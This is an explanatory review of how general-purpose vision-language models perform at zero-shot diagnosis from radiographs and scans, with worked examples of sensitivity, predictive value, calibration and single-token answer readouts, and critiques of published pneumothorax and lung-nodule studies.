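# Zero-shot diagnosis from medical images by general-purpose vision-language models, and the reliability of one-character answers

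## What it means to ask a general-purpose model for a diagnosis

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. The best-known VLMs, such as those in OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series, are general-purpose models. Their developers train them on captions, web pages, documents and photographs covering many subjects, of which medicine is only one. Because these models accept any image, people also give them radiographs, brain scans and photographs of skin and ask for a diagnosis.

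Researchers who test general-purpose models on diagnosis often ask about one finding at a time, meaning one abnormality that an image may show, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or a lung nodule. They often limit the reply to a single character: 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, or the letter of one of several options. Such a reply looks like the result of a medical test and is as easy to score. Whether it deserves the same trust depends on how the model arrives at it and on what "reliable" means.

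### How an image and a question become text

Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design with three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a large language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and converts each into a vector (a list of numbers). The merger compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single vector in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image and the question as one sequence.

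Text enters that sequence as tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model produces at each step, often a word or part of a word; a single letter or digit is usually one token. Each token also becomes a vector. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the earlier Qwen2.5-VL places image vectors in the sequence like those of any other token, which is why engineers call them visual tokens. The language model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The answer "1" takes one of these rounds, whereas a written radiology report takes hundreds.

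A vision-language model loses much of an image's detail when it converts the image into tokens. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, works on images of 896 by 896 pixels. Its encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors, which the model averages down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token thus corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, while the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung may be only a few pixels wide. OpenAI has not disclosed the image encoder of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for those models.

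A model's training matters as much as its design. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes two stages of training for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in documents from the internet and licensed sources, then adjusted it towards outputs that human trainers preferred. Neither stage aims at detecting conditions such as a pneumothorax, so any diagnostic skill the model has is a by-product. A medically tuned model gets further training on medical material. For MedGemma, which is built on Gemma 3, the developers trained the vision encoder on more than 33 million additional medical image-text pairs. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, reports a 15.5 to 18.1% gain over the base models in classifying chest X-ray findings.

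### Zero-shot use and the trained classifier

A model works zero-shot when it attempts a task with no examples in the prompt and no training on that task. For closed models, the lack of training has to be assumed, because nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included a test image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* includes this caveat about its own results.

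The older way to detect a finding is to train a classifier for it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) provides an example. An encoder trained on chest radiographs turns each image into 768 numbers. For each finding, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum of those numbers converted into a probability, using images marked "present" as positives and images marked "absent" as negatives. The resulting pneumothorax classifier can detect only pneumothorax. A VLM needs no such labelled set, and users can ask it about any finding they can name.

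A classifier also outputs a score, and its users choose the threshold above which that score counts as an alarm. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested a commercial chest X-ray tool at different thresholds. The tool caught 70% of pneumothoraces with the threshold at 6 on its confidence scale. Raising the threshold to 10 reduced false alarms but also lowered the share caught to 30%. A VLM that prints only 1 or 0 has no threshold to adjust, although users can set one on the probabilities the model assigns to those characters.

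Greater flexibility still comes with lower accuracy. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that return a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. All four were used zero-shot, in their latest versions as of October 2026. The best of the four matched or beat the published result on 8 of the 35 imaging tasks that had a comparable one. The median shortfall was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

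### One hundred invented cases

Evaluators score these systems against a reference standard, the labels they take as the truth. These labels usually come from people, who can disagree. Zhou, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating GPT-V4 (GPT-4 with Vision) on Detection of Radiological Findings*, had three readers review each report and kept a finding if at least two agreed on it.

Suppose 20 of 100 chest radiographs show a pneumothorax according to the reference standard. For each image, a model assigns a probability to the answer "1" and prints 1 if that probability is above one half. The numbers in this table are invented.

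| Probability of "1" | Answer printed | Finding present | Finding absent | Probability of the printed answer | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0.95 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0.65 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0.75 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 0.85 | 48/50 = 0.96 |
| All | | 20 | 80 | | 80/100 = 0.80 |

The model has 15 true positives (TP), 15 false positives (FP), 5 false negatives (FN) and 65 true negatives (TN). The usual measures follow from these counts:

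- Prevalence, the share of cases with the finding: (TP + FN) / all = 20/100 = 0.20.
- Sensitivity, the share of images with the finding that the model calls positive: TP / (TP + FN) = 15/20 = 0.75.
- Specificity, the share of images without the finding that it calls negative: TN / (TN + FP) = 65/80 = 0.81.
- Positive predictive value, the share of positive answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 15/30 = 0.50. The negative predictive value is TN / (TN + FN) = 65/70 = 0.93.
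- Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies within each class: (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = 0.78.

Plain accuracy is 0.80 here, the same as for a program that prints 0 for every image. That program's balanced accuracy is only 0.50, the average of its sensitivity (0) and specificity (1).

Predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

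If 2% of patients had a pneumothorax instead of 20%, the same model's positive predictive value would drop from 0.50 to about 0.08. The prevalence was also 2% for the commercial chest X-ray tool, which had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. Its positive predictive value was 0.23, so about three in four of its alarms were false.

The remaining two measures use the probabilities. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The positive case scores higher in 1,200 of them and ties in 255, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 127.5) / 1,600 = 0.83. Random guessing would give an expected AUROC of 0.5. For zero-shot yes-or-no questions about findings, Yang and colleagues report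 a median AUROC of 0.74.

Calibration error (ECE, for expected calibration error) is the average gap between a model's stated probability and how often it is right. One groups the answers by stated probability, takes the gap in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all cases:

ECE = 0.15 × |0.95 − 0.60| + 0.15 × |0.65 − 0.40| + 0.20 × |0.75 − 0.85| + 0.50 × |0.85 − 0.96| = 0.165

This model is overconfident when it prints 1 and somewhat underconfident when it prints 0. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, found such a split in GPT-4.1-Mini. It separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as comparable models did, yet its calibration error exceeded 0.39 by every method they tried. (Their AUROC compares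 right answers with wrong ones, where the AUROC above compares diseased images with healthy ones. Papers on medical VLMs use both.)

### The first radiology tests of GPT-4V

OpenAI stated in its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V that it did not consider the model fit for any medical function. Radiologists still tested it, and the most informative early study was *Toward Foundation Models in Radiology?* (Strotzer, Nieberle and colleagues, 2024), published in *Radiology*. Between February and March 2024, the researchers sent the model 515 single images, 345 of them abnormal. GPT-4V correctly named the modality (CT, MRI or radiography) for all 515 and the body region for 511. Its detection rate for abnormalities in free-text reports varied by finding, from 0% for pneumothoraces (0 of 33) to 90% for brain tumours (45 of 50).

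Those percentages are sensitivities, calculated only on abnormal images, so a model that reports disease in every image will score well. GPT-4V came close to this, with false positives in its free-text reports for 147 of the 170 healthy images. On the yes-or-no question about brain haemorrhage, it answered yes for all 25 bleeds but also for 23 of 25 healthy controls, for a balanced accuracy of 54%. Five human readers, four of them board-certified radiologists, had a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 97.2% each.

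Other groups found much the same. Zhou and colleagues asked the 13 October 2023 version of GPT-4V for a table of findings marked 1 or 0. Average sensitivity was 5.8% on one set of chest radiographs and 16.8% on another, under strict scoring that counted a finding only if its diagnostic code matched. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) asked for the most likely diagnosis on 206 images between October 2023 and January 2024, and GPT-4V got 8.3% right from the image alone. *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* reports that it identified the pathology in 35.2% of emergency images, ranging from 9.1% for ultrasound to 66.7% for X-rays.

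The review *Advancing medical imaging with language models* describes a contrasting early result from October 2023, when GPT-4V answered 61% of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge cases correctly, against 49% for human respondents. The model did best when the accompanying text was informative, and it only matched the humans on radiographic images. Huppertz and colleagues object in general to tests that use published teaching cases, because such cases are unlike clinical work and may have been in the model's training data.

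### Why evaluators ask for short answers

GPT-4V declined to answer open questions in 116 of the 412 readings by Huppertz and colleagues. Following a prepared script, they insisted and, if that failed, explained that the question served an educational purpose. When the reply listed several diagnoses, they asked the model to choose one. They eventually got a definite diagnosis for every image, but a user who asked only once would often have received none.

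Free-text answers also need a judge. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to sort replies into correct, incorrect and refused, where "refused" included any reply too vague to match a label. It reports performance both with refusals excluded and with refusals counted as errors. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a small judge model agreed with two others on 94.8% and 92.2% of 500 examples, so the choice of judge affected 5 to 8 verdicts in a hundred.

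Asking for a single letter avoids most of this. The prompt in *ClinFusion* (2026) demands one capital letter between two tags and shows examples of replies that would fail. A program then compares the letter with the correct one. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) also asks for one capital letter and no explanation, and it presents every question as an educational exercise because recent models may reject clinical ones. Fazla and colleagues chose fixed options because they provide a clear ground truth and avoid judge bias, but they concede that the format leaves out open-ended clinical reasoning. The format may also make the task easier. In the study of board-style questions, GPT-4V solved 22 of 29 multiple-choice neuroradiology cases, and the researchers suspect that the plausible options helped.

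### Three senses of "reliable"

An answer can be called reliable because software can parse it, because it stays the same when someone repeats the question, or because it is correct. Short formats were designed to make answers easy to parse, and they don't necessarily make them consistent or correct.

Parsing results depend on the parser as well as the model. Fazla and colleagues asked for the chosen letter in square brackets, but their parsing rules could not find it in up to 4.8% of samples. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, updating the parser raised the number of GPT-5 refusals from 260 to 289, though the model had not changed.

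Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice requires a separate test, which most benchmark scores do not include. MedGemma's developers, for instance, generally ran each example once. OpenAI's medical testers found that GPT-4V could give both right and wrong answers to the same question about an image. Huppertz and colleagues retested 20 images after 30 and 90 days and report accuracies of 95% and 70%. Only 29% of the first diagnoses in their study were right, even with clinical details supplied, so these figures probably measure how many of the 20 images got the same answer as the first time. A related measure, the flip rate, is how often two wordings of the same question get different answers about the same image.

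Correctness means agreement with the reference standard. An answer can be readable and repeatable but still wrong. *JMed48k* removed the images from its questions and told GPT-5 to guess on those it then declined to answer. GPT-5 gave a readable choice for 250 of 260 questions, and 25.0% of those choices were correct, compared with about 20% expected from random guessing. A program that prints 0 for every chest radiograph would always give a readable answer and always repeat it, but it would miss every pneumothorax.

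### Why every result needs a version and a date

A change of model may have caused some of the drift that Huppertz and colleagues saw, because they used the ChatGPT website over three months, in whatever version was then running. Companies also withdraw hosted models, after which nobody can rerun the tests. *CoVeR* (2026), a paper on three-dimensional scenes, reports one of its scores with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o because OpenAI was retiring GPT-4. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* places GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at the forefront, and by October 2026 Yang and colleagues were already testing a variant of GPT-6.

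The score of 0 out of 33 pneumothoraces therefore applies only to GPT-4V in early 2024. In the October 2026 tests, the best zero-shot model on each task averaged an AUROC of 0.84 for findings on two-dimensional images, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. But those models still recognised the type of scan and the body part more reliably than the disease, and the best of them reached an AUROC of only 0.54 for pulmonary embolism on CT.

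## The one-character answer and what it guarantees

In *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026), Güzel, Özenbaş and Koç tested the one-character format on a single finding, using far more images than the early GPT-4V studies. In October and November 2025 they sent 10,675 chest radiographs to GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 2 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic), and asked for a 1 or a 0 for each. The images came from SIIM-ACR, a public dataset from a 2019 competition, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel. The 2,379 images with an outline (22.3%) counted as positive and the other 8,296 as negative.

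### How every image ended up with a 1 or a 0

All three models received the same prompt, with instructions to act as a radiology assistant, analyse the radiograph carefully for pneumothorax, and "Return exactly ONE character". That character was to be 1 if a pneumothorax was "present or strongly suspected" and 0 if it was absent. The instructions don't cover weakly suspected cases, such as a faint line near the top of the lung that is probably a skin fold but might be the edge of a collapsed lung. The word "strongly" pushes such cases towards 0, to an unknown degree. Güzel and colleagues concede that the format kept the models from expressing uncertainty and may have affected their results on borderline cases.

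The researchers converted each radiograph to a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel greyscale image and supplied no clinical information. They capped replies at 512 tokens and set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is; at 0, the software always picks the most probable one.

A script then extracted the first valid digit from each reply. If a reply had no valid digit, because the model had written "Yes", "Absent" or nothing, the script sent the request once more. Images that still lacked an answer after two attempts went back to the model in a separate batch, and the researchers checked and recorded those answers by hand.

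This procedure produced a complete set of answers, but that does not show that the models followed the instruction. A refusal contains no digit, so the script would have treated it as a formatting error and asked again. The paper does not report how many replies needed a second request. Extracting the first digit could also record the wrong answer. A reply such as "No pneumothorax, confidence 10/10" would count as a 1 unless the script rejects replies with several digits, and the published description does not make clear whether it does.

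The repeat requests also dealt only with the form of the answer. When the first reply contained a valid digit, the model read that image only once, so the study did not measure how often a second reading would have agreed with the first.

### Accuracy close to that of a constant answer

The first three columns of figures below and the predictive values in the dataset come from the paper. The remaining columns are calculated from these, as is the last row, which gives the results for a program that prints 0 for every image.

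| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Positive predictive value in the dataset | Positive predictive value at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2 Pro | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 | none | none |

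The constant program is right about all 8,296 negative images, so its accuracy is 8,296 / 10,675 = 0.777. That is higher than GPT-4o's accuracy and slightly higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's. Only Gemini 2 Pro does better, by about one percentage point. It found roughly 520 of the 2,379 pneumothoraces but raised about 415 false alarms, so it classified only about 110 more images correctly than the constant program did.

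Readers can check the low sensitivity against the other figures, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence:

0.79 = 0.223 × sensitivity + 0.777 × 0.95

Solving for sensitivity gives 0.23, which matches the reported 0.22, allowing for rounding. Gemini 2 Pro missed more than three quarters of the pneumothoraces.

The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes "strong reliability in identifying normal examinations" to the models. That phrase describes their specificity, and the constant program's specificity is even higher. A doctor would want to know how much a 0 from the model lowers the chance of a pneumothorax. A 0 from Gemini 2 Pro lowered it only from 22%, the rate across the dataset, to 19%.

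The researchers compared the models in pairs using McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one model got right and the other got wrong. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but with this many images, even a one-point difference in sensitivity between Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Pro was significant (P = 0.033). The paper does not compare the models with a baseline that gives the same answer for every image.

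These counts also don't show why the models printed 0 so often, because several causes would produce the same digit. The models may not have detected the pneumothorax at all, the wording "strongly suspected" may have set too high a threshold, or the models may have an option bias towards the character 0 itself.

Güzel and colleagues cite an earlier test by Ostrovsky in which ChatGPT did much better, with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.89 on a subgroup of 200 patients. They don't explain the gap between that result and the 0.17 they found for GPT-4o. The two tests used different images and sample sizes, and possibly different model versions, and any of these could matter. The larger sample makes the 0.17 more precise, but only for this dataset, this prompt and these model versions.

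### Whether a 1 can confirm a pneumothorax

Güzel and colleagues accept that the models are unsafe for ruling out a pneumothorax. They suggest that the models' high specificity might still make them useful for ruling one in, so a doctor who suspects a pneumothorax could take a 1 as confirmation. They also propose using the models to move urgent cases up the queue.

The predictive values in the table are evidence against the first suggestion. When GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet answered 1, it was wrong more often than right, even though more than one in five images in the dataset were positive. Gemini 2 Pro's positive answers were right 56% of the time.

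How much a positive answer should change a doctor's mind depends on the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (1 − specificity). For Gemini 2 Pro it is 0.22 / 0.05 = 4.4. Multiplying the odds of disease before the answer by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after a 1 = odds before × 4.4

At a prevalence of 22.3%, an answer of 1 raises the odds from 0.287 to 1.26, which gives the 56% probability above. At a prevalence of 2%, it raises them from 0.020 to 0.090, a probability of about 8%. A 1 would make a doctor 90% sure only if the doctor was already about 67% sure. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o have lower likelihood ratios (2.9 and 2.1), so a 1 from either is even weaker evidence.

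Sorting a queue is a less demanding use, since a false alarm takes up only some time. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest radiographs, 200 of which show a pneumothorax, and Gemini 2 Pro performs as it did in the study. It would flag 534 images, of which 44 would show a pneumothorax and 490 would be false alarms. Radiologists who read the flagged images first would reach those 44 patients sooner, but the other 156 would wait behind the 490 false alarms. The commercial chest X-ray tool described earlier would move 140 of the 200 forward with the same number of false alarms.

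The high specificity is real, but it doesn't support the proposed use. A test can confirm a disease when its false alarm rate is much lower than its detection rate. Even a 5% false alarm rate is nearly a quarter of Gemini 2 Pro's 22% detection rate.

### Subgroup accuracies that do not add up

The researchers also divided the pneumothoraces by outlined area. A small one covered fewer than 10,000 pixels, which is less than 1% of the picture, and a large one covered more than 35,000, or just over 3%. The paper reports these results:

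| Model | Sensitivity: small (1,302) | Medium (839) | Large (238) | Accuracy: small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2 Pro | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The sensitivities, weighted by the number of images in each group, average to the overall figures within rounding. As expected, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Pro detected large pneumothoraces more often than small ones, but even Gemini 2 Pro missed 64% of the large ones. GPT-4o missed about four in five pneumothoraces, whether they were small or large.

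The accuracies are a different matter. In a group consisting only of large pneumothoraces, accuracy would equal sensitivity, so Gemini 2 Pro would score 0.36. The reported 0.99 must therefore include negative images. If it includes all 8,296 of them, the specificity of 0.95 limits the accuracy to about 0.95, even for a model that finds every large pneumothorax. With the reported sensitivity, the result is lower:

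(0.36 × 238 + 0.95 × 8,296) / (238 + 8,296) = 0.93

The same calculation gives 0.88 for medium and 0.84 for small pneumothoraces, where the paper has 0.94 and 0.93. (The program that always prints 0 would score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.86 on the same three groups, so high accuracies here mean little in any case.)

Part of the explanation seems to be that the subgroup calculations left out false positives. The paper reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, for each group. All nine scores are consistent with a positive predictive value of exactly 1, which is possible only without false positives. For large pneumothoraces, Gemini 2 Pro's reported F1 is 0.53. Counting its 415 or so false positives would lower that to about 0.23.

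Leaving false alarms out of the accuracies as well reproduces four of the nine figures, those of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet for medium and large pneumothoraces. The other five are higher than even a model with no false alarms could score on these groups. The clearest case is Gemini 2 Pro's accuracy of 0.93 for small pneumothoraces. Its sensitivity of 0.17 means that it missed about 1,080 of the 1,302. For those errors to make up only 7% of a group, the group would need more than 14,000 images, even with generous rounding. The whole dataset has 10,675, so no choice of negative images can reconcile this accuracy with the reported sensitivity. Only the sensitivities in the size analysis are worth relying on.

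### Lung nodules in free-text reports

The one-character format might itself have caused the low sensitivity, for example by forcing doubtful cases to 0. A study of lung nodules allows a partial comparison because its models wrote free text. According to AuntMinnie's news report *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University published the study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* on 5 August 2026. They tested six models on 247 chest radiographs, 154 with a single nodule and 93 without. CT scans had confirmed the nodules, providing a stronger reference standard than outlines drawn on the radiographs.

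Five of the models received a general request for a concise report, with no mention of nodules. The sixth, CheXpert Plus, took no text prompt. Two radiologists read the outputs and agreed on whether each indicated a nodule. The preprint, *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, gives some raw counts, including 42 of 154 nodules for LLaVA-Rad and 17 of 154 for RadVLM. Balanced accuracy in this table is calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

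| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 100% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 93.5% | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 7.8% | 88.2% | 38.1% | 48.0% |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 5.2% | 100% | 40.9% | 52.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 95.7% | 36.4% | 48.2% |

Of the six models, only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct are general-purpose; the other four were built or tuned for medical images. GPT-4o-mini reported a nodule in 6.5% of the images with one and 6.5% of the images without one, so its reports carried no information about whether a nodule was present. LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules in 29% of the nodule-free images, slightly more often than in the images with nodules.

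Nodules were present in 62.3% of the images, so a program that always answered "nodule" would have been 62.3% accurate, better than any of the six models. In the pneumothorax data, the accuracy baseline was instead a program that always answered "absent".

RadVLM and MedGemma come closest to being able to confirm a finding, since neither produced a false alarm in the 93 images where one was possible. But a model with an actual false alarm rate of about 3% could still produce none in 93 images. At that rate, most of RadVLM's positive answers would be wrong in a population where 2% have a nodule.

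Low sensitivity can thus occur without the one-character format. The comparison is limited, however, because the study measures what the models mention without being asked about nodules, and a model may leave out a nodule that it would have reported if asked. *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (2026), a notice from the University of Zurich, a participating laboratory, says that the researchers did not optimise the prompts. A direct question about nodules might have produced higher sensitivities, more false alarms, or both.

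### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

Güzel and colleagues call their temperature setting of 0 deterministic, but their script repeated failed requests. A fully deterministic model would have given the same unusable reply to an identical request. In practice, hosted models do vary. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.

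Horace He explains the main cause in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model computes its token probabilities from many such sums. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up the sums. The same radiograph and prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

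Horace He sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the model ran with calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

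These results suggest that a one-character answer is more repeatable than a long report, because rounding can change only one token. A tiny shift in probability can turn a 1 into a 0 only if the two were almost equally probable, so the unstable answers should be concentrated among the images where the model is least certain. The printed digit does not show which images these are. A model that writes out its reasoning first loses this advantage in repeatability, because the reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens and an early difference can lead to another conclusion.

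Short answers also make repeatability easy to measure. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that checking whether two runs agree is trivial when each answer is one letter. The check has to compare individual answers because the overall score can stay the same when they change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), which studied software requirements and used no images, researchers gave GPT-5 the same task three times. Its success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

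Some models also no longer let users choose the temperature. GPT-5 does not let users set it, according to the same study, and Anthropic states in its release notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. Nobody can therefore repeat the pneumothorax test on these models at temperature 0. Anthropic's software documentation gives the default as 1, at which the software draws each token at random according to its probability.

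In the hundred invented cases from the previous section, each image gets the same answer every time at temperature 0, ignoring rounding effects. At temperature 1, an image with a probability of 0.65 for "1" gets a 1 in about 65% of readings, so two readings agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. Across all 100 images, two readings would disagree on about 28. Expected accuracy would fall from 80% to about 70%, although the model's probabilities would not have changed.

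When researchers do run a model twice on each image, the raw share of matching answers can overstate the model's reliability if it nearly always gives the same answer. Gemini 2 Pro printed a 1 for about 9% of the pneumothorax images. If it had assigned those 1s at random, independently in each of two runs, the runs would still have agreed on about 84% of the images. Researchers therefore have to compare the measured agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

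## How a single answer token is chosen and read

The pneumothorax study recorded only the printed digits, so it could not show why the models printed 0 so often. Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can also see the probabilities from which the software picks the character. Erickson and Salehi examined these probabilities in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026). They used a single-token readout, whose output is the model's probabilities for the allowed answers at the first answer token.

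The study ran five models on 4,435 cases from seven tasks, without tuning any model on the tasks. Three generate text: the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and the medically tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.) The other two, Clef 27B and d1 3B, don't generate text. They are the kind of model that Yang and colleagues tested, known as decision models or System 1 models. Clef is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, so the two are a natural pair to compare.

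| Task | Input | Cases | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in chest CT reports | Text | 1,000 | 18 yes-or-no questions per report |
| Findings in Spanish chest radiograph reports | Text | 1,000 | 20 yes-or-no questions per report |
| MRI safety of medical devices | Text | 999 | Safe, conditional or unsafe |
| Lines and tubes on chest radiographs | One image | 500 | 11 yes-or-no questions per image |
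| Findings on chest CT | Whole scan | 100 | 18 yes-or-no questions per scan |
| Motion artefact on brain MRI | Whole scan | 436 | None or minimal, moderate, or severe |
| Sequence of a brain MRI | Whole scan | 400 | T1, T1c, T2 or FLAIR |

### From the prompt to a probability of 0.81

The researchers sent the three generative models one question at a time. Each prompt began with a fixed instruction to pick the best option and "Output only the letter," followed by the image, a short description of the input, the question and the options. For the MRI sequences, the options were A for T1, B for T1c, C for T2 and D for FLAIR. These four scanner settings make the same tissues appear lighter or darker. T1c is T1 after an injection of contrast agent, and FLAIR resembles T2 except that free fluid appears dark. On yes-or-no questions, A stood for yes and B for no.

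Qwen3.8-27B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers turned reasoning off, so the first token was the answer. The server returned the 20 most probable tokens at that position, each with its log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, and every drop of 0.69 halves the probability.

Erickson and Salehi illustrate the next steps with an MRI slice, for which they list the first five of the 20 tokens. The probabilities in this table are calculated from their log-probabilities. (Their values are illustrative, and the five probabilities add up to slightly more than 1.)

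| Token | Log-probability | Probability | What the software does with it | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.22 | 0.803 | Counts it as T2 | 0.81 |
| D | −1.70 | 0.183 | Counts it as FLAIR | 0.18 |
| C with a space before it | −4.10 | 0.017 | Treats it as C, but keeps only the higher value for C | |
| A | −5.30 | 0.005 | Counts it as T1 | 0.01 |
| The | −6.00 | 0.002 | Drops it, because it is not an option | |

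The software strips spaces and punctuation, drops every token that is not an option letter and keeps the highest log-probability for each letter. It then applies a softmax, which converts the remaining values into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of an option = exp(its log-probability) / sum of exp(log-probability) over all options

For T2 this gives 0.803 / (0.803 + 0.183 + 0.005) = 0.81. The probability of the letter B was so low that the value for T1c rounds to 0.00. T2 has the largest of the four values, so it is the model's answer, with a confidence of 0.81.

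This procedure works only if the server returns log-probabilities. Self-hosted servers do, but many commercial services restrict them, so their users see only the printed letter.

### Why the options are letters, and what happens when no letter appears

The answers are single letters, although class names would be easier to read, because the readout uses only the first token. "MR Safe", "MR Conditional" and "MR Unsafe" all begin with "MR", so they could not be distinguished by their first token, and other names are split across several tokens.

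Even short answer options can start with the same token. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a published prompt for rating texts from 1 to 5. The prompt ended without a space, so the models tended to produce the space first. Adding a space before each number raised the probability of the allowed answers from almost nothing to 0.99 on one model. But all five answers then began with the same space token, so every text got the same score.

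Some replies also don't begin with an option letter. Gemma 4 can write a short formatting marker before its answer even with reasoning off. Erickson and Salehi therefore let Gemma 4 and MedGemma write up to 16 tokens, and they read the probabilities at the first option letter. They needed this for 16 answers from Gemma 4 and 1,236 from MedGemma. For 7 answers from Gemma 4 and 354 from MedGemma, they found no option letter among the 20 most likely tokens and gave every option the same probability. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 159,000 questions each model had to answer, counting every slice of a scan separately.

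However, equal probabilities favor "yes" on a yes-or-no question, because the study's accuracy calculation counts a tie as "yes".

A less obvious problem is that the softmax uses only the differences between the letters' log-probabilities. If all of them were 4.6 lower in the MRI example, the letters would together hold about 1% of the probability instead of 99%. The model would almost certainly write something other than a letter, but the readout would still give T2 a probability of 0.81.

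In an extreme case, Guo and colleagues gave text-only models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get that question right. The allowed answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on "A", the answer to the quoted question, and about 5 × 10⁻¹² on the five numbers together. The scoring step still turned those five tiny values into a complete set of probabilities. Across 240 passages, the resulting forecasts from three Qwen3 models had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. When the researchers began the models' replies with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC rose to 0.62.

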